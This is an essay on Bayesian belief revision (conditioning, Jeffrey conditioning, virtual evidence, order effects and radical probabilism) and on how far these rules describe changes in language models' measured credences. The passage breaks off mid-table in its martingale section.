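# Belief revision without evidence propositions, and whether it describes how neural networks change their credences

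## Credences, conditioning and what counts as evidence for a network

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree. A person's credence in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. For example, a commuter who is fairly sure that her train will run on time might have a credence of 0.8 that it will. The theory includes norms for how a person's credences should fit together at one moment, and a rule called conditioning for how they should change when she learns something.

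Researchers who study neural networks have adopted this vocabulary. They report how confident a large language model (a network trained to predict the next piece of a text) is in a claim, and how much that confidence changes after more training or with a different prompt. It isn't obvious that conditioning describes these changes, because it has requirements that people often fail to meet, and some of them are hard even to state for a network.

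### The standard rule

At any one moment, credences should obey the axioms of probability. No credence is negative, a proposition that must be true has credence 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible propositions is true is the sum of their separate credences. The best-known argument for this is about betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone with credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. If her credences set the prices she finds acceptable, she will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so she spends $105 and gets $100 back. A set of bets like this, each fair by the agent's own credences but together guaranteeing a loss, is a Dutch book. Anyone whose credences break the axioms is open to one.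 Obeying the axioms rules out a Dutch book, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that this result needs some restrictions on which bets count.

Conditioning deals with change. Suppose the commuter goes to bed with these credences about the morning:

| | Snow overnight | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| Train late | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Train on time | 0.08 | 0.72 |

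Her credence that the train will be late is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. In the morning she opens the curtains on a white street and becomes certain that it snowed. Conditioning tells her to drop the two no-snow credences to zero and scale up the other two by a common factor until they sum to 1. Her new credence in a late train is 0.16 / 0.24, or about 0.67. In general, the new credence in A is the old probability of A given E:

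new P(A) = P(A and E) / P(E)

The evidence proposition E, here "it snowed overnight", is a statement that the agent could already assign a probability to and that she becomes certain of.

The same update looks simpler in odds. Before she looked, the odds of a late train were 1 to 4. By her credences, snow was eight times as probable given a late train (0.8) as given an on-time one (0.1). Multiplying the odds by that likelihood ratio gives 2 to 1, which is again a credence of 0.67. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), rise from −1.39 to 0.69, an increase equal to the natural logarithm of 8.

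### What the rule takes for granted

An agent can condition on a proposition E only if E already has a non-zero probability. When it does, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey states in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, conditioning correctly describes a change in credences exactly when the agent is certain of E afterwards and the probability of every other proposition given E is unchanged (a requirement known as rigidity). To prove that these conditions suffice, let p be the old credences and q the new ones. If q(E) = 1, then q(H) = q(H given E) for any proposition H. If q(H given E) also equals p(H given E), then q(H) = p(H given E), which is conditioning.

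Becoming certain of E does not by itself keep those conditional probabilities fixed. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that they should change when a person who learns that E is true also changes her mind about how it is true. If the commuter had a light dusting in mind and sees snow up to the door handles, her probability of a late train given snow ought to go up. Defenders of conditioning can easily reply that she learned something more specific ("half a metre of snow fell") and should have conditioned on that. They can say the same whenever the rule seems to fail, provided that the more specific proposition exists and the person had a credence in it, which is doubtful in some quite ordinary cases.

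In *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, Rescorla describes someone who glimpses a vase in a dim room. Using his numbers, suppose that her credences beforehand are 1/4 that it is blue, 1/4 that it is green and 1/2 that it is neither, and that afterwards they are 1/100, 99/100 and 0. She has become certain that the vase is blue or green, but conditioning on that would give each colour a credence of 1/2. Rescorla concludes that conditioning on a proposition applies only when becoming certain of it brings about all the other changes in credence.

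An expert's hunch is even harder for the defender to account for. Jeffrey borrows an example in which a listener knows that a recording of Shakespeare is by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. After a few words, her credence that it is Gielgud rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Definite features of the sound caused and justified the shift. Jeffrey argues that even if some sentence describes those features, the listener could not produce it, and would not recognise it if somebody else wrote it. An art dealer who feels that a drawing is wrong before she can point to anything in it is in much the same position.

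Credences can also change through thinking alone. Someone asked whether 391 is prime might start with a credence of 0.7, try a few divisions, and find that 17 × 23 = 391, without observing anything new about the world. The *Bayesian Epistemology* entry gives a historical example. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity accounts for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years, and he rightly became more confident in the theory. It is hard to describe this as conditioning on the logical fact that the theory implies the old data, because the axioms, on their usual reading, require credence 1 in every logical truth from the start, which would have left him nothing to learn. But falling short of that standard isn't clearly a fault. The *Dutch Book Arguments* entry points out that a person with no idea whether some sentence is a logical truth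 seems more reasonable with a credence of 0.5 than with full confidence, even though 0.5 exposes her to a sure loss.

### Reading a credence off a network

With people, the difficulty is finding the evidence proposition, but with a network even the credence is hard to find. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). That is a probability about text, and researchers have three main ways to get a number for a proposition from the network.

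One is to use the probability of an answer token. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose asking "Is it the case that p?" and comparing assent with dissent:

credence in p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has probability 0.45 and "no" has 0.15, with the remaining 0.40 spread over evasions and other continuations, the credence is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. (The full proposal adds up every way of assenting, including "sure" and "yeah".) Keeling and Street (2024) explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that a network computes a raw score for each token, then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to 1. At the usual sampling setting, the log-odds of the credence are therefore the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". For longer answers, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief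 Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, use the combined probability of all the answer's tokens, though they grant that this may not match whatever belief would guide the model's actions. If the probabilities are hidden, a researcher can ask the question a hundred times and count the answers.

Alternatively, the researcher can ask the model for a number. This works on any chat model, but the reply is sampled text and can be a poor guide to the model's credence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small models from the Qwen2.5 family. When the prompt asked for confidence from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. Another prompt set the score at one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. Answering then has a higher expected score than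 passing at any credence above 2/3, yet the models passed on 26.8 per cent of the questions where they had given 90 or more.

The last method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts (say) whether a statement is true from a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Probes can pick up information missing from the stated number, and they outperformed it in all three domains tested in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026). But a probe's success shows only that the information can be extracted from the activations. Keeling and Street observe that a probe could also succeed if the network had something like desires about the statements and the strength of those desires happened to correlate with the truth.

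These measures can differ widely. In the Qwen models, the rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe's output was 0.086, close to zero. A single measure can also vary with the text that precedes the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had already given and measured the average probability of each answer's tokens after different preceding text. The mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a probability, although the answers and weights were the same. Tracking a credence over time therefore requires keeping the wording fixed, because the effect of new wording would otherwise look like a change in credence.

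Hofweber and colleagues think that whether these methods measure anything real depends on the model. They argue that beliefs are judged by whether they are true, whereas training on raw text rewards a network only for matching the text. A model with no further training therefore probably has no beliefs, but one that developers have also trained to be truthful might. Keeling and Street judge the evidence for credences in language models inconclusive. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) checks whether a model gives an event the same probability under two descriptions. If it doesn't, its probabilities attach to wordings rather than propositions, so the probability axioms don't apply to them. A failure doesn't settle much, though, because incoherent reports, as *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, can mean either that the underlying beliefs break the axioms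 or that the measurement distorts them.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, take a more practical approach, which seems right. They gave each model 16 differently framed prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who is lying in a party game, and how a social science experiment came out. They inferred one number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time. For weak models they did much worse. Among the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90 per cent of the inferred number's predictive power, so the Qwen result may apply mostly to small models. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all this and still deny that the models believe anything.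 Attributing a credence to a network is a modelling choice, and it is justified where one number predicts many different outputs.

### The routes by which credences change

However one measures it, a network's credence can move in four quite different ways.

- Training changes the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. Each step nudges them so that the training text becomes a little more probable. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The effect carries over into every later conversation.
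- New text in the context (a document, a user's claim, a search result) changes the predictions while the weights stay fixed. The effect goes when the text does.
- The model's own output becomes input. Each token it generates joins the text from which it predicts the next one, so a model that writes out its reasoning can end up with a different credence from the one it started with, and two runs on the same question can end up apart.
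- A researcher can edit the activations directly, for instance by adding a fixed vector to them while the network processes a prompt. No weight changes and no word is added.

Most of these would fit on Rescorla's list of things that can change a person's credences, which includes testimony, a priori reasoning, and a bump on the head that leaves someone believing he is an architect. An edit to the activations looks a lot like the bump on the head. Training has no close human counterpart, which is one reason to be careful about calling it learning in the sense that conditioning requires.

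### Definite data, uncertain propositions

Jeffrey's listener has an experience but no sentence that expresses it. A network is in nearly the opposite position, because every prompt and training example is an exact string of tokens, so "this string occurred" is always available as a candidate evidence proposition. The network also had a prior probability for that proposition, which is the product of its next-token probabilities along the string. When the string is in the context, the network's predictions for what comes next are, by the same multiplication rule, its probabilities for each continuation given the string, so reading a prompt is conditioning by definition as far as probabilities of strings are concerned.

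A sensible reader can be certain that the prompt contains the sentence "the bridge is closed" and still doubt that the bridge is closed, if the sentence comes from a novel or from a known liar. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model's credence about the bridge changes as it should, given that the sentence appeared.

Training resembles conditioning even less. In a gradient step on the same sentence, the basic unit of training, the target is probability 1 for each token that actually came next. One step normally moves the network's probabilities only a small part of the way towards that target, so the network does not become certain even of the string. The step also changes weights that the network uses for everything else, which may change the probabilities conditional on that string. Although the datum is definite, nothing in the procedure makes the network treat it as a proposition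 it has learned.

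## Jeffrey conditioning and virtual evidence

Jeffrey proposed that the listener who has no sentence to condition on start from her new credence of 0.9 that the reader is Gielgud. She keeps her opinions about what follows if the reader is Gielgud and what follows if he is Olivier, and recalculates everything else. Philosophers now call this Jeffrey conditioning. It requires a partition, which is a set of propositions exactly one of which is true (here "Olivier" and "Gielgud"), and a new probability for each member, but no certainty or description of the sound.

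### From rigidity to the rule

Write P for the old credences and Q for the new ones, and read P(A | E) as the probability of A given E. Let the partition be E₁ to Eₙ, with new probabilities q₁ to qₙ. Since exactly one member is true, the axioms alone give, for any proposition A,

Q(A) = Σ qᵢ Q(A | Eᵢ)

Rigidity is the further assumption that Q(A | Eᵢ) = P(A | Eᵢ) for every A and every member of the partition. Substituting gives Jeffrey's rule:

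Q(A) = Σ qᵢ P(A | Eᵢ)

If one of the qᵢ is 1 and the rest are 0, this is ordinary conditioning. The formula also implies rigidity. Substituting "A and Eᵢ" for A gives Q(A and Eᵢ) = qᵢ P(A | Eᵢ), and dividing by qᵢ gives rigidity. The rule is therefore correct exactly when rigidity holds, and for Jeffrey nothing else needs to be justified. Whether rigidity holds depends on the case. It probably holds for the recording. The listener thinks it likely that Olivier loved Vivien Leigh and unlikely that Gielgud did, and the sound of the voice has no bearing on either opinion. Her credence that the reader, whoever he is, loved Leigh therefore falls as Gielgud becomes more probable.

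Jeffrey's best-known example has numbers. Somebody looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight, and her credences that it is green, blue or violet go from 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Suppose she also thinks that green or blue cloth has a 0.4 chance of selling tomorrow, and violet cloth a 0.8 chance. If the candlelight changed nothing about those chances, the rest is arithmetic:

| | Old credence | Chance of a sale | Old credence × chance | New credence | New credence × chance |
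|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Blue | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Violet | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Credence in a sale | | | 0.56 | | 0.42 |

Sometimes the evidence suggests the partition. Caprio and Gong (2023), in *Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics*, borrow a case from the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A hospital is about to try a new operation on three patients, and a doctor there hears that it succeeded in 80 of 100 cases at another hospital. Her possibilities are the eight sequences of success and failure. The news doesn't correspond to any set of those sequences, so she can't condition on it without enlarging her list of possibilities. But it bears only on how many of the three operations will succeed, so she can partition the sequences by that number. If she treats her patients as a random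 draw from the other hospital's hundred, her new probabilities are 0.508 for three successes, 0.391 for two, 0.094 for one and 0.007 for none. She had no opinion about the order of successes and still has none, so she divides the 0.391 equally among the three sequences with two successes.

### The smallest change

Jeffrey's rule is also the most conservative way to adopt the new probabilities, by a standard measure of how far Q has moved from P. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

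D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(w) log(Q(w)/P(w))

where w runs over the most specific possibilities, such as "green and sold". It is zero if Q and P are identical and positive otherwise. Let pᵢ be the old probability of Eᵢ. If w belongs to Eᵢ, then Q(w) = qᵢ Q(w | Eᵢ) and P(w) = pᵢ P(w | Eᵢ), so the logarithm splits into two parts and the divergence becomes

D(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) + Σ qᵢ D(Q(· | Eᵢ) ‖ P(· | Eᵢ))

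The experience fixes the first sum. The second is a weighted average of the divergences within each member of the partition. It can't be negative, and it is zero exactly when the probabilities within each member stay the same, which is rigidity. For the cloth, the first sum is 0.444 in natural logarithms. If the woman had also raised her probability of selling the cloth, given that it is green, from 0.4 to 0.5, the second sum would have added 0.014.

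Jeffrey welcomed results of this kind but denied that they justify the rule. He argued that rigidity already justifies it, and that the results show only that the measure of closeness is sensible. He thought they would be more useful as a guide where rigidity fails on every interesting partition, but a case of van Fraassen's (below) makes that view harder to sustain.

A different theorem with a confusingly similar name, by Bart Jacobs, is about inferring hidden causes from observed frequencies. *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2025) gives a short proof of it. Suppose a clinic assumes that half its patients are ill, and uses a test that comes out positive for 90 per cent of ill patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones. The clinic expects 50 per cent of results to be positive, but 70 per cent are. Under its initial assumption, a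 patient is ill with probability 0.9 after a positive result and 0.1 after a negative one, so Jeffrey's rule gives a new illness rate of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. With that rate, the clinic would expect 62.8 per cent of new tests to be positive, which is closer to the observed 70 per cent than its original prediction was.

Jacobs proved that a step like this never increases the divergence between the observed frequencies and the predicted ones. Here it falls from 0.082 to 0.011. This divergence compares data with predictions, whereas the minimum-change result compares new credences with old ones. Each time the clinic's step is repeated on the same data, the estimate moves closer to 0.75, the rate that predicts 70 per cent exactly, and a little further from the starting assumption, so somebody trying to stay close to her prior would have no reason to repeat it.

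### Targets and strengths

Conditioning on two propositions gives the same result in either order, but Jeffrey conditioning can give different results. Abram Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* illustrates this with two propositions, A and B, that support each other. The agent sets her credence in B to 0.6, then her credence in A to 0.6. The table also shows the opposite order, and its last column is explained below.

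| | Start | B set to 0.6 | then A set to 0.6 | A first, then B | 3:2 for each, either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.300 | 0.360 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| B only | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.190 |
| A only | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.185 | 0.200 | 0.190 |
| Neither | 0.300 | 0.240 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.190 |
| **Credence in B** | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.615 | 0.600 | 0.619 |
| **Credence in A** | 0.500 | 0.520 | 0.600 | 0.615 | 0.619 |

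Because A supports B, setting A to 0.6 raises B from the 0.6 she had just given it to about 0.615. If she sets A first and B second, B stays at 0.6 and A rises above 0.6.

Virtual evidence, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl argued for in the 1980s, avoids this by changing the input. Let e stand for whatever prompted the change. The agent multiplies her odds on B by a likelihood ratio, P(e | B) : P(e | not B), without having to find a proposition for e or assign it a probability. A ratio of 3:2 raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.6, as before. To apply a second ratio of 3:2, for A, she multiplies the probabilities of the two possibilities that include A by 3 and those of the other two by 2, then rescales all four to sum to 1. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result, so A and B both finish at 0.619.

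For a single step, the two methods are interchangeable. *Evidence or Marginal?* (2026) credits Chan and Darwiche with showing that both are rigid and that each translates into the other. The translation divides each new probability by the old one. In the candlelight example, this gives 0.70/0.30 for green, 0.25/0.30 for blue and 0.05/0.40 for violet, a ratio of 56:20:3.

The translation depends on the prior. Suppose a second person looks at the same cloth with priors of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, because she knows that most of the cloth in this shop is violet. If she copies the first person's new credences, she ends at 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and ignores what she knew about the shop. If she applies the factors 56:20:3 to her own priors, she ends at 0.56, 0.20 and 0.24. *Comments on Carl Wagner's Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity* (Petersen 2008) states the general principle that two people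 who learn the same thing should change their odds by the same factor.

Ordinary reports of uncertainty are often ambiguous between a new credence and a likelihood ratio. A nurse is "80 per cent sure" that a smudged test strip was positive. One patient in ten has the disease, and the test is right 90 per cent of the time for ill and healthy patients alike. If 0.8 is the new credence in a positive result, Jeffrey's rule gives a credence of 0.40 in the disease. If the nurse means that the smudge is four times as likely to come from a positive strip as from a negative one, the credence in the disease is only 0.24, because the 4:1 ratio raises the credence in a positive result from 0.18 to only 0.47. *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative* (2025) analyses a similar puzzle and traces the difference to rescaling. Pearl's method uses one constant for the positive and negative branches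 together, while Jeffrey's uses a separate constant for each. Specialists also confuse the two rules. *Evidence or Marginal?* examines messages passed between artificial neurons and finds that a formula presented as an approximation of one rule is exactly the other.

Ratios are usually more convenient for combining several sources. In another of Demski's examples, a metallurgist's tests favour an earthly origin for an artefact over an alien one by 4:1, and an anthropologist's study of its style favours an alien origin by 2:1. Together they favour Earth by 2:1, so someone who started at 3:1 for Earth should move to 6:1. This works only if the two experts' evidence is independent given the artefact's origin, which is awkward even to define when the evidence isn't a proposition in the agent's own system. Pearl thought people could still judge this independence more easily than rigidity. Demski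 adds that the anthropologist may know far more than the questioner about how common each sort of artefact is, in which case it might be better to adopt her full credence and then apply the metallurgist's ratio.

### When order stops mattering

Rudolf Carnap identified the source of the trouble in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s, which Wagner describes in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*. A credence of 0.6 reflects everything the agent has learned about B, not just the new evidence. Setting B to 0.6 as her first step raises it from 0.5 and multiplies the odds on B by 1.5, but doing so as her second step raises it from 0.52 and multiplies the odds by only about 1.38. The results differ because she learns less in the second case. *Quantum Belief Characterization* (2026) explains the order effect similarly, saying that soft evidence has meaning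 only relative to the agent's current beliefs.

In 1978 Hartry Field formalized this by rewriting Jeffrey's rule so that its inputs are ratios of new odds to old odds, which statisticians call Bayes factors. Wagner proved that two updates give the same final credences in either order if each update's Bayes factors are the same in both orders. The converse also holds under the mild condition that any two members of one partition both overlap some single member of the other. If the inputs are new probabilities instead, getting the same result in either order requires what Diaconis and Zabell called Jeffrey independence, which means that updating on either partition leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. A and B are not Jeffrey independent, because setting the probability of B to 0.6 changes the probability of A to 0.52.

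The quantity carried over to a different prior has to be the ratio of new to old odds. Jeffrey once proposed the seemingly simpler ratio of new to old probabilities, but that can't be carried over because the result may exceed 1, as it would if a credence of 0.6 were doubled. Wagner reworks Jeffrey's own example and finds that after one of the steps the probabilities add up to 441/437 instead of 1. Jeffrey found that rescaling them fixes the problem, but he never published this.

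Wagner accepts that the same learning in a different order should lead to the same credences, but he denies that the same learning means the same final probability. "The so-called 'non-commutativity' of probability kinematics has caused much unjustified concern," he writes in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002), using Jeffrey's other name for the rule. That seems right, though it moves the difficulty to deciding what somebody learned from an experience. Daniel Garber objected to Field in 1980 that if a glimpse has a fixed strength, then repeating it should lead to near-certainty. Three looks at the candlelit cloth, each with ratios of 56:20:3, would take green from 0.30 to 0.96. Yet the observer learns almost nothing from the third look at the same cloth in the same light. Field had described his ratios as the direct effect of a physical stimulus, which leaves him open to this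 objection. If they represent what the person learns, as Wagner prefers, a repeated look that adds nothing has a ratio of 1:1:1. But then the ratio also depends on what she has already seen, so nobody can determine it from the stimulus alone.

### Evidence that later news undermines

Jonathan Weisberg developed that dependence into a dilemma in 2009. Gallow's *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence* illustrates it with Sabeen, who is looking at a cube. Her credence is 0.9 that the lighting is normal and 0.1 that it comes from a trick lamp that can make anything look any colour. The cube is equally likely to be red or green, whatever the lighting. It looks red, and her credence that it is red rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Then she looks up and sees the trick lamp, so her credence should surely return to 0.5.

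If she updated on the partition "red" and "green", learning about the lamp can't lower her credence in red. Rigidity kept the probability of a trick lamp at 0.1 given red and at 0.1 given green, so for her the lamp is still irrelevant to the colour, and becoming certain of the trick lamp leaves red at 0.9. If she sees the lamp first, she knows that the red look is no evidence about the colour, so she stays at 0.5. The weight of an experience depends here on her background beliefs, which philosophers call confirmational holism. As a result, the same two experiences lead to 0.9 in one order and 0.5 in the other. She could make the order irrelevant by counting the red look at 9:1 in favour of red whatever she believes about the lamp, but she would then end at 0.9 in both orders, when she should end at 0.5.

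Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to a partition on which rigidity clearly fails. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, gives the reply in more detail, for a similar case. Imagine that all Sabeen took from the experience was a higher credence in red, with no idea whether it came from sight, hearsay or a lapse of reason. News about a lamp would then give her no reason to retreat. Of course she does know that she saw the cube, so the experience bears on colour and lighting together, and the partition needs four members. Assume that things look their real colour in normal light and that the trick lamp is as likely to make the cube look green as red:

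| | Before | After the cube looks red | After she sees the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, normal light | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Green, normal light | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, trick lamp | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Green, trick lamp | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Her credence that the cube is red goes from 0.5 to 0.95 and back to 0.5. If she sees the lamp first, it also ends at 0.5. Gallow's own solution is a rule whose input has the form "if the light is normal, the cube is red; if there is a trick lamp, nothing". The simplest version of this rule gives the same figures. Huber shows that the rule is also a Jeffrey update, on a partition that combines the theories with the evidence.

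Gallow doubts that choosing better propositions will always help. Sabeen might condition on "the cube looks red" and then learn that somebody has slipped her a drug that makes her a poor judge of how things look. Huber can again answer with a finer partition, and I think he is right that such cases don't show that the rule is invalid. But Sabeen then has to solve most of the problem before she can apply the rule, because she has to settle how the experience bears on every combination of colour, lamp and drug.

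### Choosing the partition

Some news changes a conditional probability directly. Bas van Fraassen imagined a soldier, Judy Benjamin, lost in an area that is half Red territory and half Blue. Each half contains a headquarters zone and a second zone, and she gives each zone a credence of 1/4. She then learns by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters zone. Jeffrey's rule on the partition "Red" and "Blue" cannot represent this change, because it holds fixed the probability that she is in the headquarters zone given that she is in Red territory.

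Jeffrey hoped that minimum-change principles would be a guide in cases like this. Minimising the divergence from her prior gives the Red headquarters zone three quarters of the Red probability, as it should, but it also lowers her credence in Red from 0.5 to about 0.467, even though the message contained no hint about which territory she is in. Worse, her credence in Red falls for any reported odds except even ones, so she could predict the direction of the change before switching the radio on.

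Adams conditioning handles the case better. Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, argues that a change in conditional belief can be basic, meaning that it need not come from learning some fact, and offers Adams conditioning as a rule for one kind of basic change. Benjamin sets the probability of headquarters given Red to 3/4 and leaves her credence in Red unchanged, so the two Red zones get 0.375 and 0.125 and the two Blue zones keep 0.25 each. *Adams Conditioning and Likelihood Ratio Transfer Mediated Inference* (2016) applies the method to messages between two agents. The receiver ends with the same credences whether it adopts new likelihoods for E and then conditions on E, or conditions on E first and then applies Jeffrey's rule to the hypothesis. Bradley also notes that rigidity can fail when a change in one belief gives the agent grounds for changing a conditional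 one. He concludes that conditioning methods are tools in the "art of judgment" and not valid rules of inference.

Coin tosses provide a numerical example of Yablo's objection to rigidity. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a coin, and someone learns that at least one of Al's and Betty's coins landed heads. If she learns this from a sign that rules out two tails, her credence that both landed heads should be 1/3, as conditioning requires. If instead she sees one of the two coins land heads, but can't tell whose it is and doesn't see the other, her credence that both landed heads should be 1/2, because the unseen coin is still as likely to be heads as tails. Her credence that all three coins landed heads, originally 1/8, should be 1/6 after she sees the sign and 1/4 after she sees the coin.

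Yablo proposes a rule he calls active conditioning. The agent spreads her credence over hypotheses about what the observation showed her ("that was Al's coin", "that was Betty's") and averages the old conditional probabilities with those weights. This has the form of Jeffrey's rule, with these hypotheses as the partition. The choice of partition matters because she can't read her new credences about the coins directly from what she saw. Her credence that Al's coin is heads should be 3/4, but nothing she saw looked 3/4 probable. She has to calculate it by adding the 1/2 chance that she saw Al's coin to the 1/4 chance that it landed heads out of sight.

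Defenders of conditioning would again ask for a more specific proposition, but Yablo thinks that a full description of how she came to know would be bafflingly complex. The defenders still have a point about where the missing information is. *Updating Probabilities* compares updating on the possible states of the world alone with updating on those states together with the observations that each might have produced. Jeffrey's rule, applied to the states alone, gives the right answer only under stricter conditions than ordinary conditioning requires, and few interesting cases meet them. One possible exception is a process in which every possible observation concerns the same partition. In both Sabeen's cube and the half-seen coins, the way the news arrives matters as well as its content.

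With no limit on the partition, the rule excludes almost nothing. Take the finest partition, with one member for each most specific possibility. Given any such possibility, every proposition has probability 1 or 0, before and after, so rigidity holds automatically. Any change at all then counts as a Jeffrey update, provided that it doesn't raise a credence from zero. Jeffrey knew this, and remarked that to use that partition is "simply to start over from scratch". (Defenders of conditioning have a similar manoeuvre. Gyenis (2014), in *Bayes rules all*, treats Jeffrey's rule as a special case of ordinary conditioning by allowing the set of propositions to grow.)

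*A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot* (2022) gives an exact test for whether a change in credences is a Jeffrey update on a partition coarser than the finest one. The test is to divide the new probability of each specific possibility by its old one. If at least two of the ratios are equal, the possibilities that share a ratio can be grouped into one member of the partition. Otherwise, only the finest partition works. When the agent in Demski's example set B to 0.6, the four ratios were 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.8, so the partition into "B" and "not B" was enough. If her credences had gone from 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30 to 0.31, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.29, all four ratios would have differed. Only the finest partition would then have worked, and calling the change a Jeffrey update would have been trivially true.

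To make a falsifiable claim about a network, a researcher must likewise name a coarse partition before looking at the new credences, then check whether the probabilities conditional on its members stayed the same. A training label of "0.7 green, 0.3 blue" suggests a partition, but does not guarantee that training on the label will be rigid.

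## Radical probabilism: constraints on belief change without an update rule

Jeffrey's broader view, radical probabilism, is that rational belief change doesn't require certainties or a fixed update rule, even Jeffrey's own. A person can reasonably change her credences by thinking things over, even if she has learned no new proposition and some of her conditional probabilities have changed. Some constraints still apply, and nearly all of them concern how a person's current credences fit with the credences she expects to have later.

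### The assumptions Jeffrey dropped

Demski's *Radical Probabilism* breaks the classical view into five assumptions:

1. Dynamic belief: a rational agent has different credences at different times.
2. Static rationality: at any one time, her credences obey the axioms of probability.
3. Empiricism: her only reasons for changing them are observations, meaning propositions that she learns.
4. Dogmatism of perception: once she has learned a proposition, her credence in it is 1.
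5. Rigidity: learning it leaves the probabilities conditional on it unchanged.

Dogmatism of perception and rigidity together amount to conditioning, and empiricism adds that the agent never has any other reason to change her beliefs. Jeffrey rejects all three but keeps dynamic belief and static rationality. According to Bradley, Jeffrey also rejects the idea of an ideal, unbiased starting point for learning about the world.

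The disagreement over certainty matters least, because a radical probabilist can allow credences of 0 and 1. Giving up empiricism and rigidity changes much more. Demski calls a change that violates rigidity a fluid update, and associates it with having had longer to think. Most people can say in advance that if they saw little green men land in the garden, they would probably believe they were hallucinating. But they can't say what they would conclude if shown a convincing proof of a mathematical claim that nearly all experts reject, because they would need to think about it first.

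In place of the three rejected assumptions, Demski puts a single requirement, that nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent.

### What the bookmaker has to know

David Lewis's Dutch book argument for conditioning makes this look like a mistake. The commuter's credence in snow is 0.24, and her credence in a late train given snow is 2/3. Suppose that if she saw snow, her credence in a late train would become 0.5, and that a bookmaker knows this. In the evening he sells her two bets, both fair by her credences. One costs $66.67 and returns $100 if it snows and the train is late, but he refunds her if it doesn't snow. The other costs $4 and returns $16.67 if it snows.

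If there is no snow, he refunds the first bet and keeps the $4. If there is snow, he buys the first bet back at her new price of $50. Her winnings on the second bet exactly cover her $16.67 loss on the first, so she again loses $4 overall.

But if snow would have taken her up to 0.8, the same plan would leave her $26 ahead. The bookmaker would have had to take the other side of both bets to profit from that change, so he must know in advance which way she will depart from conditioning. A Dutch book is supposed to expose a fault in the agent's own credences, so the bookmaker can't use information she lacks. Lewis's argument therefore applies only to someone who already knows how she would respond to snow. If she knows this and expects to become certain of the snow, she should condition. If she knows but expects to remain uncertain, the argument supports only rigidity, and so Jeffrey's rule.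 If she doesn't know how she would respond, the argument supports neither conditioning nor Jeffrey's rule.

Under the weaker requirement that remains, she should now expect her credence after seeing snow to be 2/3 on average. For example, she might think snow is equally likely to move her credence to 0.50 or to 0.83. Demski states this requirement without proving it and warns that it may need further conditions.

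### The martingale property

The central constraint drops the evidence altogether. Today's credence in A should equal the agent's own expectation of her later credence in A:

P(A) today = expected value, today, of P(A) tomorrow

The martingale property requires someone's credence today to equal her expectation of her credence tomorrow. To see why it should hold, suppose her credence in A is 0.6 today, but she thinks it is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9 tomorrow, so she expects 0.7. A bookmaker sells her a certificate that will pay, in dollars, whatever her credence in A is tomorrow. She pays $0.70 for it, which is what she thinks it is worth. He also buys from her, for $0.60, a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. Tomorrow he sells the ticket back to her at her new price, which is exactly what he owes her on the certificate, so she loses $0.10 whatever her new credence is.

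| Her gains and losses, in dollars | If tomorrow's credence is 0.5 | If tomorrow's credence is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
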